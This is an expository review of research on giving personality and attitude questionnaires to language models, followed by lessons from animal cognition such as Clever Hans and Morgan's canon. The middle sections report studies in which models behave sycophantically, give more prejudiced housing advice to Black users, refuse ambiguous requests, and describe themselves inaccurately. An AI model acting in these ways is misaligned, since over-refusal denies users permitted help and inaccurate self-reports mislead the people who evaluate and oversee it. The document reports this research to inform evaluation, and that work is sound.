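In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested the Big Five on a much larger sample of 244 models from 49 families. They first examined the content validity of five inventories, meaning how well the items cover the attribute in a way that suits the respondent. The original human items fell short, but items adapted for language models could reach an acceptable standard. The researchers then gave the best inventory to all 244 models, so unsuitable items, such as those about parties or belongings, are unlikely to fully explain the results.

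Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. This is a serious problem for a construct meant to describe how individuals differ. A ranking of models by agreeableness could easily reflect other sources of variance instead of differences between the models.

With enough repeated answers, a test can detect a difference between models even if it is too small to matter. Suppose that model identity accounts for 3% of the variance in single answers and independent chance for the other 97%. Averaging 100 answers per model leaves the 3 points from model identity unchanged but cuts the 97 from chance to 0.97. Model identity then accounts for 3 / 3.97, or about 76%, of the variance in the averages. This may be why *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) reports statistically significant differences on every Big Five trait except neuroticism.

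Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or more, so any two of them shared at least 85% of their variance. In people, the Big Five are only weakly correlated, which is why psychologists treat them as separate traits. Four scales that correlate this closely are measuring one thing. It could be a preference for flattering answers, since being kind, curious, organised and sociable have little in common except that people approve of them. A response bias might also contribute, depending on how the items are keyed.

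This result is compatible with the one from role-play. A model can play a character who is sociable but careless even if models themselves do not differ from one another in these ways. The same questionnaire can therefore separate five traits among one model's characters but not among 244 models, which is why researchers have to check measurement invariance for each population.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training moved scores towards socially desirable traits. Serapio-García and colleagues found that base models' answers were mostly unreliable, which complicates how to interpret this shift. If a base model's answers barely depend on the items, its scores will tend to sit near the middle of the scale and will move once the model learns to answer coherently. This doesn't explain why scores move systematically towards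 the desirable end, but a plausible explanation is that models are trained on what people approve of. If so, a high agreeableness score may partly reflect how a developer trained the model to present itself.

### The Pinocchio dimension

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for whatever dimensions emerged from the models' answers. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, thinking style, values and well-being, one item at a time. For each questionnaire, they calculated a single score per model, weighting the items by how the models' answers varied together instead of using the human scoring key. They applied principal component analysis to these scores. This method, a relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance.

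The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, about as much as 21 of the 45 questionnaires contribute together. The second accounted for 12.0%. Ignoring the arbitrary sign, the first component correlated .946 with a questionnaire on empathy, .938 with one on mindfulness and .929 with a broad personality inventory. These questionnaires are supposed to measure different attributes, but among models their scores largely reflected the same tendency.

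Plisiecki and colleagues tried to identify the tendency in three ways. First, they analysed the wording of 1,324 items. The items that models with high component scores endorsed more strongly than low-scoring models did tended to be about bodily symptoms and distress, such as dizziness, trembling and grief. Items at the other end of the component were more about organisations and hospitality. But wording predicted only 6.9% of the variation in how items related to the component.

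Next, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about "I feel dizzy" because some attribute feelings to themselves and others do not, the disagreement should shrink when they all describe a person. For each item, the researchers divided the variance between models under the neutral prompt by the variance under the human prompt. The items with high ratios included some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also some about persistence and appearance. A score that gave more weight to high-ratio items correlated .864 with the main component. Both scores came from the same neutral answers, which made a high correlation more likely. The human prompt may also encourage conventional answers on any subject, although the result survived checks for a general loss of variance.

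Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and the researchers could match 289 of these items to the component. Items with more inner-life content were more positively related to the component, and more socially desirable items were more negatively related to it. Both relations held when the researchers considered all six properties together, but the relation was stronger for desirability (standardised coefficient −.406) than for inner-life content (.233).

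Plisiecki and colleagues named the component the "Pinocchio dimension", presumably after the puppet who wants to become a real boy. Models that score higher more readily endorse statements a person might make about feelings and sensations. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, at −10.34, and Command-R7B the highest, at 8.05. The researchers stress that endorsing such statements is not evidence that a model has the experiences.

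The name fits only part of the pattern. Together, the six ratings explained just 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. Some of the strongest individual items don't fit the name either. An item about loneliness, an inner experience, was negatively related to the component, while one about friendship at work was positively related. The students also barely agreed on which items depended on living in the human world, so the study could not properly separate whether an item describes an experience from whether it describes a human life.

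They also did not rate whether agreeing with an item raises or lowers the trait score. The bias that Meyer and colleagues found could affect many questionnaires and contribute to a common component. It can't fully explain that component, because a respondent that agreed with everything would endorse the loneliness item too.

### A large share of small differences

Zierahn and colleagues found that differences between models accounted for 3% of all the variance in Big Five scores. Plisiecki and colleagues considered only the differences between models and found that a single component captured 47.1% of that variance. These figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals, and one dimension can dominate the differences between models even if those differences are small. Plisiecki and colleagues also rescaled every questionnaire to have the same variance, so a questionnaire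 on which models barely differed counted as much as one on which they differed widely.

The questionnaires also matter, because a battery with items about nausea, grief and inner speech leaves more room for models' answers to differ on whether they have experiences than a Big Five inventory adapted for AI does. Even so, both studies found fewer distinct dimensions than the human tests were designed to measure, and both found a connection with social desirability. It is not yet known whether the four merged traits belong to the Pinocchio dimension, but researchers could test this by giving the same models both sets of items.

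Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that the dimension comes from post-training, when developers teach models to be agreeable and discourage them from presenting themselves as human. Large differences between models from the same company complicate this idea. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, far above GPT-5.4-Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. If developers were aiming for a particular position, their models should score closer together. The researchers propose testing open models saved at successive stages of training to see when the dimension first appears.

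## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

A trait would be worth measuring if it predicted behaviour, even if nobody could name it properly. A hospital choosing an AI assistant wants to know whether the assistant will go along with a doctor's mistake, and a housing agency wants to know whether it will treat Black and white clients alike. Testing for these behaviours directly takes many sample conversations and people to rate them. A questionnaire takes far less work, but it is useful here only if its scores are related to the behaviour.

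We should not set too high a standard for how well questionnaire scores predict what models do, because broad traits are poor predictors of specific actions in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites human research in which the correlation between a personality trait and a particular behaviour rarely exceeds .20. The correlation between people's intention to do something and their doing it is higher, at about .47.

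### Prejudice on paper and in practice

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared 17 models' answers to three established questionnaires with how those models behaved in realistic tasks. The questionnaires measure sexism (with items such as "Women are too easily offended"), racism against Black Americans, and the importance people attach to five moral values, such as fairness and respect for authority.

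To measure sexist behaviour, the researchers had each model write reference letters for 48 invented candidates, half women called Kelly and half men called Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. They counted words that earlier studies had linked to stereotypes of men ("leader") or women ("warm") and calculated how unevenly the letters used them. To measure racism, they had users who described themselves as white or Black ask where to live in ten US cities. The score was the difference in prosperity between the neighbourhoods the model recommended to each group. For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report an underperforming colleague, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

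The researchers rated the questionnaires' reliability as moderate. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon usually made little difference, but reversing the order of the answer options often did. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items, while the larger Qwen 2.5 14B did so for 91%. The scores also related to one another roughly as they do in people, with models that scored higher on sexism tending to score higher on racism.

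Across the 16 models that could follow the task instructions, no questionnaire score had more than a weak positive correlation with the matching behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. The pattern was clearest for racism. Within a model family, larger models tended to get better questionnaire scores but gave Black users worse recommendations. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users, measured on the researchers' index, was 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

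Model size might explain both parts of this result. A larger model has probably learned more about which survey answers people find acceptable, and about which neighbourhoods are rich and who lives in them. The smallest model tested, Gemma 3 1B, had a gap of 0.01, perhaps because it had learned too little about the neighbourhoods to favour anyone. If so, the housing task measures knowledge of neighbourhoods as well as prejudice. Even then, a housing agency that used the questionnaire to pick the fairest model would tend to pick an unfair one.

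The evidence on sexism is weaker. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about Kelly will usually count as more stereotypically female than an otherwise identical letter about Joseph. The models' scores on this measure also ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, so there was little variation for questionnaire scores to predict.

The researchers suggest that a blunt statement about women may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. They also suspect that the fixed answer scale contributes to the mismatch between questionnaire scores and behavior, since people mostly use these models by writing to them freely.

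### Broad traits and specific intentions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with personality. They gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then tested them on tasks adapted from ones psychologists use on people. A card game measured risk-taking, and a word-association task measured stereotyping. To measure honesty, they checked whether a model's confidence in its factual answers was justified and whether that confidence stayed the same when the model reviewed them. To measure sycophancy, they checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

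Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, 68% matched the human direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. Telling models to be self-controlled likewise raised their self-regulation scores without reliably changing how they played the card game. Serapio-García and colleagues found that character prompts also change the text a model writes, but a model can adopt an agreeable style without becoming more likely to give in when a user disagrees.

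One weakness of this study is its reliance on the Big Five, which would predict such tasks poorly even in people. Much of the analysis also compared repeated runs of the same model, which differed only in the system prompt, the temperature and chance. If a model's agreeableness hardly varies between runs, it can't predict much of the difference in behavior between them.

In their follow-up, Kocielnik and Han addressed the first weakness by asking models about specific intentions rather than general traits such as caution. An item might read, "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, stated intentions and attitudes correlated .40 on average with behaviour on the first three tasks, close to the human figure. The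 best Big Five traits correlated only .06 to .07 with behaviour on the same tasks, which was indistinguishable from zero.

For implicit bias, the correlation was −.59, meaning that models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar reversal. But it is a serious failure for anyone relying on the model's statement.

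When the researchers moved the questionnaire and the task into separate conversations, nine of the 11 models no longer showed a positive relation between the two. The correlation fell only from .67 to .53 for honesty, but from .47 to −.07 for sycophancy. The models' self-reports about sycophancy stayed fairly consistent between the two arrangements, but their behaviour was almost uncorrelated (−.02). Rating a policy just before the task apparently acted as a weak instruction to follow it. Users rarely give an assistant a questionnaire before asking for help, so separate conversations are the better guide to ordinary use, and Kocielnik and colleagues recommend them for safety testing.

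Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behaviour even more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They rewrote questionnaire statements as statements about the advice a model would give, then built 2,262 scenarios directly from those statements. Across 25 models, self-reports still predicted recommendations poorly. For example, models often agreed that one should think before acting, but then recommended the impulsive option.

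*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found the opposite error on a scale for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete scenarios. The gap averaged 47.5 percentage points on this scale and 22.7 across all the scales. Users therefore can't correct self-reports by assuming that they are always too favourable. The questionnaires missed much of the models' behaviour even though it was consistent, with profiles calculated from two separate halves of the scenarios correlating .933 on average.

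### A questionnaire written for machines

All these studies took their constructs from human psychology, so the failures could mean either that human trait words are the wrong vocabulary for describing models or that models' statements about themselves are uninformative in any vocabulary. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to separate these explanations by asking models about things that models do.

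Contreras began with 12 tendencies that earlier research had found to vary between models, including over-refusal (declining harmless requests), agreeing too readily with users, and adding unrequested detail. For each, Contreras wrote 20 statements to be rated from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with a choice of four responses, for a total of 300 items. A typical statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The statements describe visible behaviour instead of feelings, and they avoid words such as "always" because they tend to draw the same answer from every model.

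Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras applied factor analysis to the first 15 runs of the 240 rated statements, kept the 100 statements that fitted best, and checked the result on the other 15 runs. The analysis produced five factors, whose loadings were nearly identical in the two halves (a similarity of at least .957, where 1 is a perfect match). Cronbach's alpha was at least .930 for every factor. None of the factors had a statistically reliable correlation with any Big Five trait.

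This replication is limited because both halves contain the same 25 models. It shows that these models answer consistently, but other models might produce different factors. Contreras also repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. Most of the factor structure remained, but the verbosity factor weakened considerably without OpenAI's four models.

To sample behaviour, Contreras sent every model 20 everyday requests, five times each, producing 2,500 responses. One request, for restaurant recommendations, left room for strong opinions. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on all five factors. Each judge skipped responses from its own developer's models. In total, 151 people also rated 300 of the responses, with a median of 37 human ratings per model. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

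| Factor | What a high score describes | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user, structures answers, engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | stays within the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
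| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Human and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports barely correlated with the human ratings (average correlation .09, 95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

Noisy ratings could be to blame, since noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying relation is strong. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

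corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

For verbosity, reliability was about .99 for the self-reports but only .31 for the human ratings. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation between them from .40 to about .7 (.40 / √(.99 × .31)). After the same correction, the correlations for the other four factors were between −.18 and .26, so noise does not explain why those self-reports failed to predict the ratings.

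Guardedness is the most informative case. Its human ratings were the most reliable of the five, and people and AI judges agreed on it most, so the models evidently differ in how cautious they are. Their self-reports did not reflect these differences. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below the average for the models, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was 1.98 standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

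Even the correlation for verbosity, the exception, is uncertain. It was .40, but with so few models, its confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also had a correlation of only .12 with the number of words a model produced, compared with .44 for people's ratings of verbosity. Contreras suggests that the self-reports track unrequested additions, such as offers of further help, more than length. The verbosity scale also retained few reverse-keyed statements, so a response bias could still affect its scores.

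### When AI judges agree with AI self-reports

On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. Using AI judges is a common and cheap way to rate model output, and a developer who checked the questionnaire against them alone would have concluded that it worked. The association with the judges' ratings did not weaken when Contreras controlled for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the responses. It may arise because post-training gives models a shared idea of a good assistant, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

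The difference between .53 and .18 is suggestive at best. It was statistically significant (p = .04) in a single test, which Contreras did not adjust for the study's many other comparisons. The AI judges also rated all 2,500 responses, while people rated only 300, so the human averages are noisier. Correcting for that noise raises the human figure to .26, which still leaves a wide gap. The practical advice is sound even if the difference is smaller, because AI judges can stand in for people only after someone has compared their ratings.

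### How much the new items settle

Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of models' self-report, since the constructs in this study do not come from human psychology. The evidence for this is weaker than the study was designed to provide. Its 25 models include several from the same developers, and Contreras estimates that about 50 would be needed to confirm a true correlation of .40. The five-factor model also fit the data poorly overall. It scored .646 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least .90, even when statements could load on several factors.

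Contreras took the topics of the items from research on model behaviour but derived the five factors from the models' answers. The factors therefore capture differences in how models describe themselves, and their behaviour might vary in other ways. This is less of a concern for most of the factors, because people and AI judges could see the differences and broadly agreed on them, but more of a concern for deference, where their agreement was only .25.

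A harder problem is that the questionnaire's two formats, rated statements and scenarios, ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.067. Both formats covered the same 12 tendencies, so a model that rates itself as cautious should also choose the cautious response in a scenario. If two sets of questions about the same tendency disagree this much, at least one of them is a poor measure of it. Contreras compared only the rated statements with behaviour, so the result of that comparison counts most strongly against agreement scales. Contreras accepts that such scales may elicit a survey-taking manner that has little to do with how a model converses.

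Writing items that suit models is not enough to make a questionnaire predict their behaviour. The new items asked about refusals and disclaimers instead of parties and belongings, and they gave highly consistent scores, but on four of the five factors those scores barely predicted what people saw the models do. Contreras suggests using the questionnaire to study how training shapes models' self-descriptions, and advises anyone making claims about a model's caution or helpfulness to rate samples of its behaviour instead.

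## What research on animal minds teaches about testing non-humans

Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so the psychologists who study them have always had to rely on behaviour. Researchers in this field, comparative cognition, study species from worms to chimpanzees and have argued for over a century about how to judge a mind unlike their own. One mistake is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to a non-human without sufficient evidence. The opposite mistake, which the primatologist Frans de Waal named anthropodenial, is to deny an animal a quality that it does have.

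People anthropomorphize easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes. Almost everyone described the shapes in human terms, such as fighting or chasing one another. The temptation is stronger with a living animal. Teachers still warn students with the story of a horse whose defenders in print included a general and a school board member.

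### The horse that seemed to count

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping a front hoof. By 1904 he appeared to read, add, work out dates and recognise musical notes. A deliberate trick seemed unlikely because his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed in these abilities and Hans also answered questions from other people.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the solution with his answers when nobody did. With numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card. For addition, the horse's owner, von Osten, whispered one number in his ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the problems knowing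 the answers.

Hans was evidently getting the answers from people, and Pfungst used large blinders to find out how. Hans answered 89% correctly in 56 tests where he could see the questioner, but only 6% in 35 tests where he certainly could not. Pfungst kept another 11 doubtful tests separate, because including them could hide this difference. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Hans could sometimes see round the edge. He answered 24% correctly in 25 tests where he clearly did not see the questioner, and 72% in 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted doubtful tests as unseen, which gives Hans a score of about 53% across those 64 tests and looks like real knowledge.

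Hans took his cue from the questioner's head movements. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When Pfungst asked for 13 taps but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20 times.

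Hans did have a remarkable ability, which his admirers mistook for arithmetic. He responded to movements so small that people who did not know about them never noticed them, even when watching closely.

### Animals that fail for the wrong reason

Object permanence is the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. In the hardest standard test, an experimenter puts a toy in a container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there and then shows the empty container. Children aged about two search behind the screen. Dogs seemed to do the same, but further experiments suggested that they mostly searched near where the container had ended up.

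Dogs' success in another version of the test depends on how the containers move. An experimenter hides food in one of two identical containers at the ends of a beam, then turns the beam while the dog watches. After a 180-degree turn, dogs do no better than chance, which seemed to confirm that they lack the ability. But this turn leaves an empty container where the full one was, so the scene looks the same as before and the food's old location competes with its new one. Dogs find the food after a 90-degree turn, which leaves neither container in an old position. They also find it if the beam stays still and their owners lead them halfway round it. They fail again when a screen hides the 90-degree turn, so they are not simply smelling the food.

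A review of this research, *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, concludes that dogs can understand an invisible displacement, in which the container holding the object moves, and that they remember it well. But a dog can solve the beam task by watching the right container, whereas in the children's test it has to work out that the toy stayed behind. The successes with the beam therefore show that the 180-degree failure was misleading, but not that dogs can make the harder inference. Similarly, cats fail most tests of invisible displacement but pass versions closer to situations they meet in life, according to *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* (2024).

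Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how it shows on a particular task, and many features of a task can make performance a poor guide to competence. In the mirror test of self-awareness, researchers paint a mark on an anaesthetised animal's forehead and later watch whether it touches the mark when it sees its reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) reports that dogs fail this test but pass one based on smell, in which they spend less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs. Gorillas may fail the mirror test because they treat eye contact as a threat. An animal that recognises itself will also fail if it doesn't care enough about the mark to touch it.

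Unequal procedures can also create apparent differences between species. Researchers usually test apes from behind a barrier, for safety, and dogs in the open. In *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, Clark and Leavens (2019) put dogs in a child's playpen and tested whether they could follow a pointing gesture to the right cup. When the same dogs were tested with and without the playpen, it did not affect their ability to follow the gesture, but they more often chose no cup when inside it. When separate groups took the two versions, the dogs in the playpen did no better than chance. The evidence is mixed, but it is enough to make a simple comparison of caged apes with free dogs unreliable.

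Researchers can also hold animals to too high a standard by overestimating humans. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, which means judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of what human minds do. For example, a critic might refuse to call a crow's problem-solving intelligent because the crow relied on cues in its surroundings, although people rely on such cues all the time. A fair comparison has to apply the same doubts to humans and animals. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who is sceptical of many claims about clever animals, argues that simple and unconscious processes also explain more of human behaviour than people expect.

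Researchers sometimes score tests by treating the human response as correct. Young children readily copy even the pointless steps in a demonstration, and apes mostly do not. Researchers have described this as a success for the children and a failure for the apes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could as easily praise the apes for finding the more efficient solution.

### Morgan's canon

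Students of comparative psychology learn a rule meant to prevent anthropomorphism. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a "higher" psychological process if a "lower" one can fairly account for it. According to Andrews's *How to Study Animal Minds* (2020), "lower" in current textbooks usually means associative learning or responses that a species shows without training, and "higher" means reasoning, planning or insight.

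Associative learning comes in two main forms. In classical conditioning, an animal connects two stimuli, as when a dog that has often heard a bell before meals starts to salivate at the bell alone. In operant conditioning, the animal connects an action with its consequences. For example, a cat shut in a puzzle box tries many movements until one happens to open the door, and over repeated trials it learns to make that movement quickly. Both forms are widespread among animals, and a critic can often come up with an associative explanation for a clever performance after the fact.

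Philosophers have objected to Morgan's canon partly because nobody has given a satisfactory account of "higher" and "lower". The boundary between association and cognition has also blurred, since some theories now explain associative learning as animals linking inner representations of things. Mike Dacey argues that an associative model describes only partially and abstractly a process that may well be cognitive.

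The appeal to simplicity also has problems, because an explanation may involve fewer kinds of mental process but more separate learned rules. Elliott Sober argues that simplicity makes a theory more plausible only given background assumptions about the particular case, so no general rule can settle which explanation is better. When the evidence does not favour either explanation, a scientist would normally leave the question open, but under the canon they must accept the lower one. Sober writes that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Simon Fitzpatrick proposes replacing the canon with evidentialism, the principle that researchers should not endorse any explanation, high or low, unless the evidence favours it over its rivals.

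Irina Mikhalevich adds that following the canon can create the evidence that seems to support it. If researchers put their effort into building and testing simple models, those models will improve and accumulate successes while complex ones remain undeveloped. A later researcher may then look at the record and conclude that simple explanations are usually right.

The canon is easier to defend as a claim about how common a process is. Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich argue that Morgan himself rejected simplicity as a guide. He thought that higher faculties evolved from lower ones and would therefore be rarer in nature. Read this way, the canon supplies a starting probability that evidence can outweigh. Suppose that evidence from related species makes an associative explanation four times as likely as causal reasoning at the start, and an experiment then gives a result that is ten times as likely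 under causal reasoning. The odds are now 10 to 4 in favour of causal reasoning. Under the textbook version of the canon, researchers would still choose the associative explanation as long as it could fairly account for the result.

Suspending judgement is harder when somebody has to act. In 2013 campaigners asked a New York court to make the owner of Tommy, a chimpanzee seen living alone in a dark shed, justify keeping him there. Their case relied partly on evidence about chimpanzees' cognitive abilities. Jonathan Birch argues that when research clearly bears on policy, the standard of proof should reflect the harm done by each kind of error. He suggested that one credible indicator of sentience in at least one species should be enough to treat the whole order as sentient. Michael Woodruff thought this standard too lenient, while Rachael Brown thought it too strict when several weak lines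 of evidence point the same way.

### Reading minds or reading behaviour

In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute mental states to others. Some later results suggested that they might. For example, a chimpanzee may seek out only the food that a dominant rival cannot see. The most obvious explanation is that the weaker animal understands what the stronger one sees, but it may have learned only that a dominant chimpanzee tends to take food it is facing when nothing is in the way. A chimpanzee following that rule would make the same choices without understanding that others see.

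The dispute lasted because each new success could be explained either by theory of mind or by rules about behaviour. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued that theory of mind explains all the results, while the alternative needs a new rule for every experiment. Fletcher and Carruthers complained that defenders of the rule-based explanation propose the necessary rule only after they know the result. Andrew Whiten also thought that mind-reading was the simpler account, because one inner variable can link many behaviours. Suppose a chimpanzee can use four cues, such as open eyes and a turned head, and has five possible responses. Connecting every cue to every response takes 4 × 5 = 20 links. If the cues all feed into one inner judgement, "she can see it", which guides all the responses, 4 + 5 = 9 links are enough.

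Using a single judgement to connect the cues to the responses does make the explanation simpler, but that judgement need not be about a mind. A judgement about geometry, such as "There is a clear line from her eyes to the food", would connect the same cues to the same responses. Cecilia Heyes objects that explanations in terms of mental states may merely be simpler for us. Sober himself found that the data did not support an argument from simplicity for either side.

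Failures were inconclusive too. When chimpanzees did badly, researchers often blamed an unnatural task or a poor design and changed the experiment. That can be the right response, as with the dogs and the rotating beam, but it means researchers can keep a hypothesis after almost any single result.

A more informative experiment tests a situation in which the two explanations predict different behavior. Suppose an animal has looked out from behind a new kind of barrier and knows whether it blocks the view. It has never watched anyone else behind such a barrier, so it can't have learned a rule about how they behave. If it still anticipates what another individual can see, it is probably drawing on its own experience. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports that dogs did not do this, although they might still understand something about seeing in more familiar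 situations. Some primates may understand more than what others can see. *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) notes evidence that some can attribute beliefs to others, which researchers usually test by checking whether an animal grasps that someone else is mistaken.

### What errors reveal

Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos and colleagues argued in 2022 that research on animal minds pays too much attention to whether animals succeed at a task, since many different processes can produce the same success. They recommend signature testing, which identifies a mental process by its whole pattern of errors, limits and biases. This pattern, or signature, is stronger evidence for the process when it rules out more of the competing explanations.

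Pfungst's records on the horse Clever Hans are a good example of how errors can help explain an animal's answers. A horse that could count, but badly, should make mistakes close to the right answer. When the questioner did not know the number, Hans tapped 17 for a 10, 9 for a 3 and 14 for an 8. He also gave Wednesday as the fourteenth day of the week. These look like the errors of an animal that kept tapping while it waited for a signal to stop.

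When the questioner did know the number, Hans was sometimes out by one. This is only weak evidence that he wasn't counting, because a careless counter would make the same mistake. But Pfungst found that the error depended on when the questioner's head jerked. Hans gave one tap too many if the jerk came late and one too few if it came early. Sometimes it came when he had started to lower his foot for another tap but could still pull it back, so he seemed to catch his own mistake.

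The effect of distance was even more revealing. Hans answered accurately when the questioner stood within three and a half metres. Between four and four and a half metres, only a third of his answers were correct, and beyond that none were. This decline would make sense if Hans was relying on small movements, which are harder to see from farther away, since distance doesn't affect the difficulty of a sum. Von Osten, who carried out most of these trials, thought they were testing the horse's hearing.

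Signature testing works best when each hypothesis specifies in advance what kind of failure to expect. The hypothesis that crows understand causes predicts that they will solve certain puzzles but gives little idea of which ones they should fail. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) recommends a related approach for comparing species. Differences in senses, movement, motivation and upbringing can all affect scores, and researchers have rarely managed to standardise their procedures. The paper therefore favours problems that researchers have studied by several methods, with variations within each, and looks mainly for differences in kind rather than amount.

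### Profiles in place of yes or no

Detailed results often fit neither "has the ability" nor "lacks it". In 2021 Starzak and Gray proposed breaking causal understanding into separate questions: what kinds of causal information an animal can pick up, which sources it can use, how it processes and combines the information, and how flexibly it acts on it. A yes-or-no test would give the same result for two animals that both learn to get food with a tool, even if one learns only from its own attempts and the other also learns by watching.

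This approach also partly eases the dispute over association. An animal might acquire causal information by associative learning and combine it by some other process, so researchers would no longer have to choose a single explanation. In 2020, Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton similarly proposed treating animal consciousness as having several dimensions.

Profiles matter partly because abilities do not always occur together. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition* summarises a review by Juliane Bräuer, Natalie Uomini and colleagues that covers 40 years of research. Chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each highly sophisticated in one area but poor in others that psychologists generally believed to go with it. Averaging scores across those areas would hide what is most interesting about each species. A profile still depends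 on its tests, because a bad task can produce a low score on one dimension just as it can produce a failure on a pass-or-fail test.

### How far to trust the experiments

Many findings in this field rest on few animals. The screen that ruled out smell in the rotating-beam experiment involved six dogs. With so few, one unusual animal can change the result, and chance can hide a real difference or create a false one. Larger samples are possible with pets. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* (2023) tested 84 dogs, a number few laboratories could match with chimpanzees. The researchers had used a simulation to choose a target of 68 and registered it in advance. They kept 63 dogs after excluding those affected by mistakes, interference or lack of interest.

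In a survey of 210 researchers who study animal minds, about 90% agreed that replications are important and 79% disagreed that there are enough. Michael Beran is more positive. He calls the field "an absolute beacon for replication efforts", because researchers often begin a new series of experiments by repeating the one that inspired it.

A failed replication seldom settles whether the original finding was right. The new study usually differs from the old one in its animals, housing or procedure, and researchers can blame the difference, as they regularly have in work on chimpanzee mind-reading. Researchers also leave some studies unpublished. The median respondent in the survey expected to publish 80% of their studies, and 29 respondents gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing the rest. If failures go unpublished or get explained away, the published record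 will look more reliable than it is. New consortia such as ManyPrimates, ManyBirds and ManyDogs are trying to fix this by pooling animals across laboratories.

### New concepts or refined ones

Episodic memory is the memory of particular events in one's own life, such as last night's dinner. People consciously relive the event and can describe it. Animals cannot describe it, so for a long time there was no obvious way to test them for episodic memory. In 1998, Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found a way by testing for the parts of the concept that affect behaviour. An animal with episodic memory should know what happened, where and when.

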